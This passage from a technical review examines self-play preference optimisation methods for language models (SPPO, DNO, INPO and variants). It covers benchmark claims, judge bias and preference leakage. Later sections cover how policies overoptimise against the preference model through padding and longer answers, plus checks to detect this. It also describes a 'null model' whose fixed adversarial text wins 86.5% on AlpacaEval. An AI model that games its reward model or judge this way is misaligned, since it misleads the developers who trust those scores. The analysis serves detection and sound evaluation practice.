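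Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.07). A high correlation across existing models does not guarantee that the score stays accurate for a policy trained to score well with a similar judge. Dubois and colleagues point out that a feature can stop predicting quality once developers optimise for the metric.

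Arena-Hard has 500 difficult problems, mostly technical. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but the opponent is an older model, GPT-4-0314. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions and no opponent, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Rosset and colleagues note that the grading instructions never define the grades, for instance how a 7 differs from a 5, so small differences on MT-Bench mean little. SPPO raised Mistral's average from 7.51 to 7.59, equivalent to about one extra point on 13 of the 160 graded answers.

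### The claims made in 2024

The original papers reported these AlpacaEval 2.0 results, from the starting model to the final policy.

| Method | Starting model | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 17.1 → 28.5 | 14.7 → 31.0 |
| SPPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 → 38.8 | 22.6 → 39.9 |
| DNO, 60,000 prompts | Orca-2.5 7B | 10.8 → 22.6 | 7.0 → 25.0 |
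| DNO, 600,000 prompts | Orca-2.5 7B | 10.8 → 33.1 | 7.0 → 34.4 |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 16.0 → 42.6 | – |

These scores were very high for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. INPO's policy scored higher than Claude 3 Opus, which had 40.5% and was then one of the strongest models available.

The results on the other benchmarks are more modest. On Arena-Hard, *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* lists 37.8% for INPO and 60.4% for Claude 3 Opus. INPO's policy beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 8 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 3 on Arena-Hard. Training raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 10.2% to 37.8%, so it helped with hard problems too. But beating a much larger model on AlpacaEval doesn't mean that the small model is generally better.

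### Comparing like with like

Rosset and colleagues summarised their larger DNO run as a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but this compares a raw win rate at the start with a length-controlled one at the end. The length-controlled win rate rose by 22.3 points, from 10.8% to 33.1%, and the raw win rate rose by 27.4 points, from 7.0% to 34.4%.

The starting point was also an early checkpoint, taken after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. Two more epochs of the same fine-tuning raised the LC win rate to 15.9% without any preference training. Measured from that score, the gain is still large at 17.2 points, but the run used ten times as many prompts as the other DNO experiments, and Rosset and colleagues did not train a DPO baseline on the larger set.

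Chen and colleagues, who developed the S-SPPO variant, made the same kind of mistake in 2026. They wrote that their method roughly doubled Mistral's LC win rate, from 14.72% to 30.84%, but 14.72% is Mistral's raw win rate. Its LC win rate was 17.11%, so the gain was 13.7 points instead of 16.1.

Comparisons between methods also depend on which iteration of the competing method is used. After three iterations, SPPO led Wu and colleagues' own iterative DPO run by 6.2 points (28.5% against 22.3%). But the DPO run had peaked at 24.2% in its second iteration, and a developer could have stopped there. Against that checkpoint, SPPO's lead is 4.3 points.

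The comparison also included a published model from Snorkel, trained using iterative DPO with the same starting model, prompts and preference model. Its LC win rate was 26.4%. SPPO therefore led the best available DPO model by 2.1 points on LC win rate, and it led by 0.8 points on raw win rate. Leads this small could be due to chance. With 805 prompts, a raw win rate of 30% has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of up to 2.3 points if the results are independent.

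Both models answered the same prompts, so a developer can get a more precise estimate by averaging the per-prompt differences. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.6 points. AlpacaEval also reports a standard error for the LC win rate, but Tsai and colleagues warn that it measures only the error of the regression fit. It was at most 0.26 points in their experiments, which makes LC differences look far more certain than they are. None of these standard errors includes variation between training runs.

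### One model, several scores

A model's score can change without any training. Llama 3 8B Instruct has an LC win rate of 22.9% in Wu and colleagues' results, 24.8% in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* and 28.3% in one of two sets of results from Chen and colleagues, a range of 5.4 points.

Much of the variation in reported scores comes from the judge's configuration. Chen and colleagues scored their S-SPPO policies with two configurations, which they call the GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo annotators. The reported average lengths are identical, so both configurations apparently judged the same answers. The Mistral policy's LC win rate was 30.8% under one configuration and 36.1% under the other, and the Llama 3 policy's was 41.0% and 47.5%. S-SPPO's lead over SPPO was much steadier, between 1.2 and 2.7 points in all four comparisons. Comparing differences measured under one configuration is therefore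 safer than comparing scores from different papers.

On Arena-Hard, Wu and colleagues reported a score of 23.3% for their final Mistral policy, but Tang and colleagues got 19.2% when they retested the released model. Tang and colleagues also added penalties to SPPO to make RSPO, and their RSPO policy scored 22.9%. That is 3.7 points above their own retest of SPPO but 0.4 points below the original score.

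The retest is the better baseline if Tang and colleagues scored both policies the same way. But their scores for the starting model (12.6%) and Snorkel's model (20.7%) are identical to those Wu and colleagues reported, and were probably copied. If the new set-up generally gives lower scores, those two figures are too high to compare with the retest. S-SPPO leads by 0.6 points over the original 23.3%, which Chen and colleagues used as their baseline, and would lead by 4.7 points over the retest. Scoring all the models again in one session would settle both questions without any training.

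Two implementations of the same recipe can differ by more than SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model. Snorkel's model and Wu and colleagues' final DPO model came from the same recipe, and the same team evaluated both, but their length-controlled (LC) win rates differ by 4.1 points, almost twice that lead.

SPPO's AlpacaEval result seems reproducible. Tang and colleagues ran SPPO again for nine iterations, and their best checkpoint reached 29.2%, close to the original 28.5%. The replication was not fully independent, since two of the researchers had also worked on SPPO.

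By contrast, when Tsai and colleagues ran SPPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the model ended at 31.3%, slightly below its starting score of 31.7%. Their online DPO run ended at 29.9%. They had tried only two learning rates for each method and drew no conclusions about either method. Their results show how easily a method can look useless when it is used as a baseline and only lightly tuned.

### Judges that also trained the policy

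Only some of the results have an outside judge.

| Experiment | Labels the pairs | Writes teacher responses | Judges AlpacaEval | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | PairRM | – | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| INPO | 8B pairwise model | – | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| DNO | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Tsai and colleagues' main DNO runs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 |

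In the DNO experiments, GPT-4 Turbo both labels the training pairs and judges the result, so the same biases affect both steps. If it overrates a certain tone or layout, training makes the policy use that style more, and the benchmark score rises even if people would see no improvement. The teacher responses can also inflate the score, because the policy learns to write like GPT-4 Turbo and language models tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own.

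The same concern applies to the most recent DNO results. Tsai and colleagues raised the LC win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. The trained Llama model scored above Llama 3.1 70B, which had 41.4%. These figures are not comparable with the 2024 scores because the judge and the opponent are both different.

Against GPT-4-0613, the trained Llama model's LC win rate rose from 49.6% to 70.2%. This opponent comes from outside the training loop, but GPT-4o is still the judge, so the overlap remains.

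Li and colleagues (2026), whom Tsai and colleagues cite, call this problem *preference leakage*. They found that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge had also generated the data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data belonged to the same family. Those percentages come from other experiments, so they cannot simply be subtracted from a DNO win rate.

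Tsai and colleagues' runs with other labellers provide a partial check. The 8B model gained 8.4 LC points against GPT-4o when Llama 3.1 70B scored the answers, compared with 13.6 when GPT-4o scored them. The difference could arise because GPT-4o is a better labeller, or because the GPT-4o judge favours a policy trained on its own preferences. The raw win rates in the two runs were almost the same, at 47.5% and 48.3%.

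Leakage from the judge is unlikely to explain the gains from this kind of training in general. SPPO and INPO raised LC win rates by 11 to 27 points without using GPT-4 in their training loops. PairRM did learn partly from GPT-4's labels, but such a small network has far fewer of GPT-4 Turbo's quirks than GPT-4 Turbo itself.

In a more extreme case, the judge preferred useless answers. Zheng and colleagues (2025), also cited by Tsai and colleagues, built a "null model" that answers every prompt with the same adversarial text. It has an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, twice INPO's, even though its answer ignores the question. A high win rate alone is therefore not evidence of quality, even after length control. The result doesn't show that any self-play policy has learned such a trick, and reading a few dozen answers would reveal one this crude.

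The easiest remedy is to have models from other families judge the policy's existing 805 answers, and have people judge a sample of them. If most of the gain remains, leakage was a minor factor. Tsai and colleagues list a judge from outside the GPT family among the most important additions to their study.

### How much of the gain comes from the game?

A self-play run combines a preference model, fresh answers in each round, a loss, and sometimes a teacher. The game contributes only the rule that each answer is rewarded according to its win rate against the current policy.

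We can estimate what the game adds by checking how much of the gain a simpler method achieves from the same starting model. The shares below are calculated from the published LC win rates.

| Full method | Simpler method | Start | Simpler | Full | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral | Best of 16 answers, no training | 17.1 | 22.5 | 28.5 | 47% |
| SPPO, Mistral | Snorkel's iterative DPO | 17.1 | 26.4 | 28.5 | 81% |
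| DNO, Orca-2.5 | Offline DPO | 10.8 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 74% |
| DNO, Llama 3.1 (Tsai and colleagues) | Offline DPO | 31.7 | 37.0 | 45.3 | 39% |
| DNO, Mistral (Tsai and colleagues) | Offline DPO | 6.8 | 7.1 | 18.4 | 2% |
| INPO, Llama 3 | Iterative DPO | 16.0 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 47% |
| INPO, Llama 3 | INPO with Bradley–Terry labels | 16.0 | 37.6 | 42.6 | 81% |

The preference model alone accounts for a good part of SPPO's gain. Using PairRM to choose the best of sixteen answers gives nearly half of it without changing the policy, but requires generating sixteen answers per prompt. After training, the policy gets much of that benefit with a single answer.

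Offline DPO uses only existing answers and involves no self-play game. Its share of the gain ranges from 2% to 74%, so no single figure describes what the DNO loop adds. The loop's contribution depends on the starting model, how that model's answers compare with those in the dataset, and how well each team tuned its baseline. The teacher also contributes to the rest of the gain, since removing its responses lowered the score of Tsai and colleagues' Llama policy by 6.9 LC points.

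Matching SPPO's scores does not require self-play or repeated sampling either. SimPO, an offline method that trains on a fixed set of pairs, took the same Mistral model to 32.1% in Tang and colleagues' comparison, 3.6 points above SPPO. Tsai and colleagues cite 44.7% for SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where SPPO reached 38.8%. The training data and tuning may have differed, so these scores do not show that SimPO is the better algorithm.

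The INPO experiments are the closest to a controlled comparison because all the methods start from the same model and use the same pairwise preference model for three iterations.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

SPPO beats iterative DPO on AlpacaEval and matches it on the other two benchmarks. INPO leads on all three, which needs an explanation.

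Cyclic preferences can explain only a small part of INPO's advantage over iterative DPO. INPO led by 14.1 points with the pairwise model and by 9.3 with Bradley–Terry labels, which rule out cycles. About two thirds of the advantage therefore remains without cycles, and the rest may come from the pairwise model's better accuracy on some kinds of questions.

The penalty for leaving the starting model contributes little too. Without it, INPO still reached 41.6%. What remains is mainly INPO's loss.

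But this loss does not always do well. Without the penalty, INPO's formula is the IPO loss with the current policy as the reference, which is also the natural way to run IPO iteratively. When Wu and colleagues ran iterative IPO on Mistral, it finished at 20.1%, only 3 points above the starting model, while essentially the same update gained 25.6 points in the INPO study. The studies used different starting models, preference models and settings, and these evidently explain more of the gap than the choice of algorithm does.

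The methods are much closer on tests with checkable answers. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* reports averages over six academic benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, general knowledge and following explicit instructions. The starting model scored 55.5, iterative DPO 58.8, SPPO 59.5 and INPO 60.0. INPO's lead over iterative DPO is 1.2 points on these benchmarks, compared with 14.1 on AlpacaEval. Most of INPO's advantage therefore shows up in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of open-ended answers. That advantage may include real improvements in clarity and helpfulness, which the academic benchmarks don't measure.

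### A comparison that could separate the causes

A better experiment would add one ingredient at a time, keeping the starting model, prompts, number of updates and tuning budget the same:

1. Train with DPO on one round of the policy's own answers.
2. Sample fresh answers in each round, still using DPO.
3. Replace the DPO loss with a self-play loss such as INPO's, with labels that cannot form cycles.
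4. Use the full pairwise preferences.

Comparing the first two runs shows the effect of fresh samples, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of the loss. None of the four runs should use a teacher's responses. Repeating the series with those responses would show what they add.

The last step is the one that tests general preferences. INPO's experiment replaced a separately trained reward model with a pairwise model, which changed both how accurate the labels were and whether they could form cycles. A cleaner control would fit one score per answer to the pairwise model's probabilities and use those scores to label the pairs in the third run. The two sets of labels would then come from the same source and differ only where a single score per answer cannot reproduce the pairwise preferences. If the fourth run does no better than the third, modelling those preferences brought no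 measurable benefit on that set of prompts.

Each run would need several repeats. If the final score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 2 points, eight repeats of each run give the difference between two averages a standard error of 1 point, just enough to detect a 2-point effect. Chen and colleagues measured about 66 minutes per SPPO iteration for Llama 3 8B on eight H100s. At that rate, 32 runs of three iterations would take roughly 106 hours. A university laboratory could manage this, although tuning would require more computing time.

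The experiment should also use newer models. The 2026 papers on S-SPPO and DNO still use models released in 2023 and 2024. A stronger policy makes different mistakes, and a small preference model such as PairRM may no longer distinguish the policy's good answers from its bad ones. GPT-4 Turbo is too weak an opponent for today's best models. Once a policy wins nearly every comparison, the benchmark can't show whether further training improves it.

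## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the preference model

Self-play can raise the policy's win rate under the preference model while people come to like its answers less. Several published runs show signs of this, but most of the signs have another plausible explanation, because researchers rarely tracked the preference model's scores and an outside judge's scores through the same run. Tracking both takes few resources compared with training. Most remedies only slow the exploitation. Correcting the preference model's error requires new labels on the policy's own answers.

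### A padded answer takes over

A milder version of answer D, the answer that the preference model overrates, is an ordinary answer with padding. The preference model gives it a 90% chance of beating any other answer, but people prefer it only 20% of the time. All the other answers are equally good, and the starting model produces D one time in a thousand.

As before, the only equilibrium is to answer D every time, and the convergence theorems still hold. But people prefer the starting model's answer 80% of the time.

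D's win rate is 0.4 higher than that of the other answers, whatever the current policy, so each round of the multiplicative weights update with $\eta = 1$ multiplies D's odds by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. The last two columns compare the policy with the starting model.

| Rounds | D's share (%) | Win rate, preference model (%) | Win rate, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
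| 10 | 5.2 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| 15 | 28.8 | 61.5 | 41.4 |
| 20 | 74.9 | 79.9 | 27.6 |
| 25 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 21.3 |

Very little changes in the first ten rounds, but D becomes dominant within the next ten. After round 10, the win rate as judged by people has fallen by only 1.5 points, which an evaluation on 800 prompts could not distinguish from chance.

With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, D's odds at equilibrium are $e^{0.4/\tau}$ times its starting odds. D ends at about 5% with $\tau = 0.1$, about 75% with $\tau = 0.05$, and practically 100% with $\tau = 0.008$, the value Munos and colleagues used for summarisation. The first two shares match rounds 10 and 20 in the table. In this example, the penalty has the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run after $1/(\eta\tau)$ rounds.

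A limit on the KL divergence may not help either. A policy that always answers D is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats from the starting model, so a limit of 10 nats allows it. The same limit would stop an answer with a starting probability of one in a million from reaching probability 1, since that would take 13.8 nats.

Sampling also gives some protection against very rare answers. One SPPO iteration samples about 100,000 answers, so a one-in-a-million answer would usually not appear. D would appear about 100 times, and nearly every copy would rank first among the five answers to its prompt and become a training example. But padding can also grow gradually if the preference model slightly favours the more padded of any two answers, because each round can start from the previous round's most padded ones.

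### Overoptimization before self-play

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern for ordinary reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the score by

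$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the initial gain and $\beta$ measures how quickly the small model's errors offset that gain. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, as it does in the example with D.

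Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall for DPO and IPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Quality often began to fall during the first pass through the data. But their pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the result applies to self-play only by analogy.

The SPPO, DNO and RSPO papers contain no such curve for a pairwise preference model. Researchers could produce one by adapting the 2022 design. A large pairwise model would label the training data for a small one in place of people. The policy would then train by self-play using the small model's preferences, and both models would judge every checkpoint. Plotting the two win rates against the KL divergence would show how far self-play can safely go with a preference model of a given size.

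### IPO under PairRM

The clearest published case of exploitation is the iterative IPO run by Wu and colleagues, in which PairRM kept preferring the newest policy while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, fell. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, also fell, from 43.8% after the first iteration to 37.5% after the third. GSM8K problems have definite answers, so a quirk of GPT-4 Turbo cannot explain that second drop.

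Wu and colleagues blame PairRM's bias toward long answers, but their best-of-16 results complicate this explanation. IPO's average answer did grow from 1,693 to 2,660 characters in the second iteration, when its LC win rate fell. But PairRM doesn't simply pick the longest of a policy's answers. When it chose among sixteen answers from the original Mistral model, its choices averaged 1,529 characters, compared with 1,676 for the model's ordinary answers. Its choices among the answers of Snorkel's DPO model were also slightly shorter than average.

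PairRM also processes only the first 412 tokens of each answer, which excludes much of IPO's extra text. Perhaps PairRM favours the kind of opening that long answers tend to have, such as a list of headings. Because of the limit, nothing in training discourages rambling at the end of a long answer. A developer could test the idea about openings by cutting both answers to the same length before PairRM compares them. If IPO still wins, length itself is not the cause.

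Whatever the mechanism, PairRM's score rose while two outside measures fell. This pattern fits the definition of overoptimization better than anything in the DNO or SPPO results.

### Longer answers and weaker arithmetic under DNO

DNO's answers changed length more abruptly. Rosset and colleagues report that the policy's average sampled answer grew from 162 to 671 words after one iteration, even though the judge's rubric rewarded conciseness. They call this "wasted computation optimizing towards a spurious signal". After the second iteration, the average fell to 361 words, while GPT-4 Turbo's mean score rose from 4.61 to 5.25. The prompts differed between rounds, but the score evidently did not depend on length alone.

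The first iteration of their larger run shows a clearer warning sign. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7.0% to 10.7%, but the LC win rate fell from 10.8% to 9.0% and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.88 to 6.53. Answers also more than doubled in length. A developer who looked only at the raw win rate would have thought the model was improving. The next iteration raised all three scores.

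MT-Bench fell again between the fourth and fifth iterations, from 7.24 to 6.75, below its starting score, while the LC win rate jumped from 22.9% to 32.1%. GPT-4 models judged both benchmarks, so a difference between model families cannot explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. MT-Bench partly recovered to 6.97 in the last iteration. The single training pass over the pooled pairs from all three smaller DNO iterations had a lower raw win rate on AlpacaEval than the full loop (18.3% against 25.0%) but a higher MT-Bench score (7.70 against 7.48). Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts.

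The drop in the GSM8K score is too large to be sampling error, since a score on its 1,319 problems has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing the drop across methods makes it harder to attribute to the preference model.

| Starting model | Method | Source of labels | GSM8K, start (%) | GSM8K, third iteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5 7B | DNO | GPT-4 Turbo | 63.5 | 54.2 |
| Orca-2.5 7B | SPIN | None; the teacher always wins | 63.5 | 44.8 |
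| Mistral 7B | Iterative DPO | PairRM | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Iterative IPO | PairRM | 41.9 | 37.5 |
| Mistral 7B | SPPO | PairRM | 41.9 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPPO | PairRM | 75.9 | 74.9 |

SPIN lost twice as much as DNO without using a preference model. The three Mistral runs used the same preference model and prompts, yet DPO lost nearly 10 points and SPPO lost none. The loss function and the way each method builds its pairs therefore matter at least as much as the labels. One possible cause is that DPO training can make both the winner and the loser less likely, as an earlier section described.

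The decline was also specific to arithmetic. DNO's average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, with a gain of nearly 12 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. A falling score therefore does not prove that the policy has exploited the preference model, but capability tests are still worth running because a 9-point loss in arithmetic matters to users whatever caused it.

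### The longest answers

Answer length grew most in the replication by Tsai and colleagues. Over three DNO iterations, the average AlpacaEval answer from their Mistral model went from 1,375 characters to 2,424, then 5,365, then 7,506. In the last iteration, answers grew by 40% while the LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 fell from 38.7% to 38.2%, though the LC win rate against GPT-4o kept rising.

With the same judge and procedure, answer length varied greatly with the starting checkpoint. When Tsai and colleagues gave Mistral ordinary supervised fine-tuning before DNO, its final answers averaged only 2,030 characters. Its final LC win rate against GPT-4o was also lower, at 12.6% compared with 18.4%. GPT-4o's preferences therefore do not determine length by themselves, although the policy with longer answers did score better with GPT-4o as the judge.

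Some of the growth in answer length may come from how the evaluation generated answers. After the second iteration, the model's answers averaged 2,951 characters on UltraFeedback prompts at a temperature of 0.7, but 5,365 characters on AlpacaEval at a temperature near zero. The prompts differ, but a near-zero temperature also makes language models more likely to repeat themselves until they reach the token limit. If that happened here, the extra text is a decoding fault, not something the judge rewarded. In the Llama run, about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, which helped raise the mean to 3,786 characters, compared with a median of 2,796.

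Tsai and colleagues note that exploitation would produce this growth in answer length, but that longer answers can also be more informative. They did not compare answers of matched length, and they recommend adding that comparison, along with tests for lost capabilities.

### SPPO run for nine iterations

The original SPPO experiments stopped after three iterations, too early to show a slow decline. Tang and colleagues repeated the Mistral run and continued it for nine iterations in total.

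| Iteration | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 24.0 | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 29.8 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.5 | 28.3 | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 28.3 | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 3,402 |

The LC win rate peaked at the third iteration and then barely changed until the seventh, when both win rates dropped. The final policy still scored well above the original model's 17.1%. Between the third and ninth iterations, answers became two thirds longer and the LC win rate fell by 4.7 points, while the raw win rate fell by only 1.2.

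Tang and colleagues suggest that the policy had overoptimized against PairRM. This is plausible, but they did not report whether the policy's win rate under PairRM kept rising in later iterations. If it did, the run is a clear case of overoptimization, but if that win rate also stalled, training had stopped working.

Reusing prompts is another possible cause. Each iteration uses a third of the prompts, so the fourth, when the LC win rate began to fall, would have been the first without new ones. The policy's answers may also have become too similar to give useful contrasts, although their measured diversity changed little over the first three iterations.

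Two further results are consistent with the explanation based on PairRM's errors. A reverse KL penalty reduced the later decline, and replacing PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter preference model brought SPPO on Llama 3 to about the level that the penalty reached with PairRM. Neither result settles the question, because a penalty would also limit overfitting to repeated prompts, and a larger preference model gives better labels from the first iteration. The missing experiment is nine iterations with new prompts each time, judged by both PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo.

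Tang and colleagues also illustrate the danger with a small artificial game whose training objective differs from the true one. Unregularised self-play reaches the wrong equilibrium, while a penalty for moving away from the starting point keeps the solution closer to the right one. The penalty was bound to help because they placed the true equilibrium between the starting point and the wrong equilibrium. For a language model, nobody knows in advance whether the better policy lies between the starting policy and the one that unregularised self-play would reach.

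### The best-of-16 argument

Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not overoptimize against PairRM in three iterations. Their evidence is the LC win rates in the table, which show that PairRM can still pick out better answers from the trained policy.

| Policy | Ordinary answer (%) | Best of 16 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral | 17.1 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
| SPPO, iteration 1 | 24.8 | 28.7 | 3.9 |
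| SPPO, iteration 2 | 26.9 | 31.2 | 4.3 |
| SPPO, iteration 3 | 28.5 | 32.1 | 3.6 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.4 | 30.0 | 3.6 |

The example with D shows what this test can detect. After round 10, D makes up 5% of the policy's answers, and the policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by people, is 48.5%, a barely noticeable drop from 50%. But sixteen samples have a 57% chance of including at least one D, which the preference model will nearly always choose. People would prefer the chosen answers to ordinary ones only 34% of the time, which would be obvious from a hundred comparisons. PairRM's positive result is therefore evidence that SPPO's policy had no common, harmful type of answer that PairRM ranked high and GPT-4 Turbo ranked low.

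The test compares answers with one another, so it can't detect a flaw they all share, and it is much weaker once the exploit has spread. By round 25, nearly all sixteen answers are D. Selection then replaces one D with another, and the chosen answers win about 49% of human comparisons. Selection would even help if the preference model can still distinguish good D answers from bad ones.

Best-of-16 also stays close to the policy, with a KL divergence from it of at most $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$ nats, while more training can move much further away. PairRM may be reliable within that distance and unreliable beyond it, which would be consistent with the later decline in the nine-iteration run.

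The test did not distinguish SPPO from Snorkel's model, which also gained 3.6 points even though its GSM8K score had fallen from 41.9% to 36.8%. Wu and colleagues report no best-of-16 result for IPO's third iteration, which would have been the most useful case because they suspected that policy of exploiting PairRM. Although failing the test is a strong warning, passing it rules out only some kinds of exploitation.

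### Monitoring a run

A developer can combine these checks into one routine. It needs a few hundred to a thousand held-out prompts that play no part in training, plus an outside judge from a different model family than the labeller and any teacher. After each iteration:

1. *Compare the new policy with the starting model and the previous policy, using both the preference model and the outside judge.* The warning sign is a preference-model win rate that keeps rising while the judge's stalls or falls. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points.
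2. *Repeat the comparison at matched length.* Keeping only pairs of similar length works when the two policies' lengths overlap. When they don't, the developer can ask the starting model for more detailed answers and use those as the opponent. If the trained policy cannot beat them, training may have taught it little more than to write at length.
3. *Run tests with checkable answers*, such as mathematics, coding and explicit formatting instructions. These detect lost abilities without relying on a judge.
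4. *Run the best-of-16 check.* A falling gain means that the preference model is becoming less useful on this policy's answers, and a negative gain is a reason to stop.
5. *Record the median length, the share of answers that reach the token limit, and the KL divergence from the starting model.* These cost almost nothing and help to explain changes in the other scores.
6. *Read the answers on which the preference model and the outside judge disagree most.* Fifty are enough to notice a habit such as padding, flattery or needless headings.

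People should check the outside judge from time to time, because it may be another language model that shares the preference model's biases. With 400 human comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

A reasonable *stopping rule* is to stop after two consecutive iterations without a new best score from the outside judge, and to keep the best checkpoint. With the LC win rate as that score, the rule would have ended the nine-iteration SPPO run after the fifth iteration and returned the third checkpoint. In the IPO run, it would have returned the first. Stopping at the first fall would be too hasty, since the larger DNO run first fell from 10.8% to 9.0% and later reached 33.1%, although GPT-4 Turbo was not an outside judge in that case.

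A large drop in capability test scores should also stop the run, even if the judge's score is still rising. The limit depends on the product, since a drop in arithmetic that would make a tutoring model unusable may be acceptable in a writing model.

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many checkpoints, that score is probably too high. If nine equally good checkpoints each had an independent error of 1.6 points, the highest score would be about 2.4 points too high on average. The developer therefore needs new prompts for the final evaluation, and preferably a second judge.

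### Shrinking verdicts on similar answers

S-SPPO (Chen et al., 2026) weakens the training signal when two answers are alike. In the example with D, if D makes the same points as the ordinary answers, with a similarity of 0.95, this adjustment lowers its win rate against them to 0.52. At $\eta = 1$, D then needs about 345 rounds to grow from 0.1% to half of all answers, compared with about 17 without the adjustment.

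However, the adjusted win rate is still above one half, so the equilibrium without a penalty is to answer D every time. S-SPPO delays this outcome, which is valuable if a run lasts only a few iterations. It is less effective against errors that change the content. If the preference model overrates confident but false claims, the two answers may have low similarity, and most of the mistaken signal remains.

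Chen and colleagues add a loss term that pushes the two answers' internal representations apart, and they also bound how far it can move the equilibrium. If the term has weight $\lambda$ and its size is at most $M$, no opponent can win against the new equilibrium with probability above $1/2 + 2\lambda M$ in the adjusted game. With normalised representations $M$ is 1, so a weight of 0.01 would limit any opponent's win rate to 52%. The bound applies to the adjusted preferences, not to what people would prefer.

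S-SPPO beats SPPO by 1.2 to 2.7 LC points, but this alone doesn't show that the policy exploits PairRM less. A direct test would compare the policy's win rate as judged by PairRM with its win rate as judged by an outside judge over many iterations, with and without the adjustment.

### Risk-sensitive and pessimistic objectives

The risk-sensitive games of Horwitz and colleagues, which give bad outcomes more weight, can help when people disagree about an answer, provided that the preference model's outputs reflect the disagreement. They do not help with D, because the preference model gives D a 90% win rate against every ordinary answer, so a measure that avoids risk would also favour D as the safest choice.

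Risk aversion helps only if it accounts for the chance that the preference model is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues object to treating estimated preferences as the truth, and a *pessimistic objective* is one natural response. The developer could train five preference models on different samples of the data and use the lowest probability they give. If four of them give D a 90% chance of being preferred and the fifth gives it 30%, the objective uses 30% and no longer favors D.

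Taking the lowest probability helps only if the models disagree. If padded answers tended to win throughout the human comparisons, all five models will probably learn to give them high probabilities of winning, and the lowest will still be high. Pessimism also means that the argument for training a single model and the usual convergence proofs need new justification, because opponents' probabilities of winning no longer sum to one. In the example, D's lowest probability is 0.3 and its opponent's is 0.1.

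A chi-squared penalty is a pessimistic method that needs no extra models. Huang and colleagues proposed it for offline training in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), arguing that estimates are least reliable for answers the reference policy rarely gives. In the example with $\tau = 0.05$, D ends at 0.9% under this penalty instead of 75% under KL, because the chi-squared penalty lets an answer's probability grow roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$ rather than exponentially.

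The same penalty would hold back a rare answer just as strongly if people loved it. Tang and colleagues clipped the penalty's gradient, so their run cannot show how well the full penalty limits exploitation.

### Retraining the preference model

Of these remedies, only new labels can distinguish D from a rare good answer. Retraining the preference model between rounds, as Munos and colleagues suggested, means the game is no longer fixed, but a developer can keep the model fixed within each iteration and replace it only when the monitoring results justify it.

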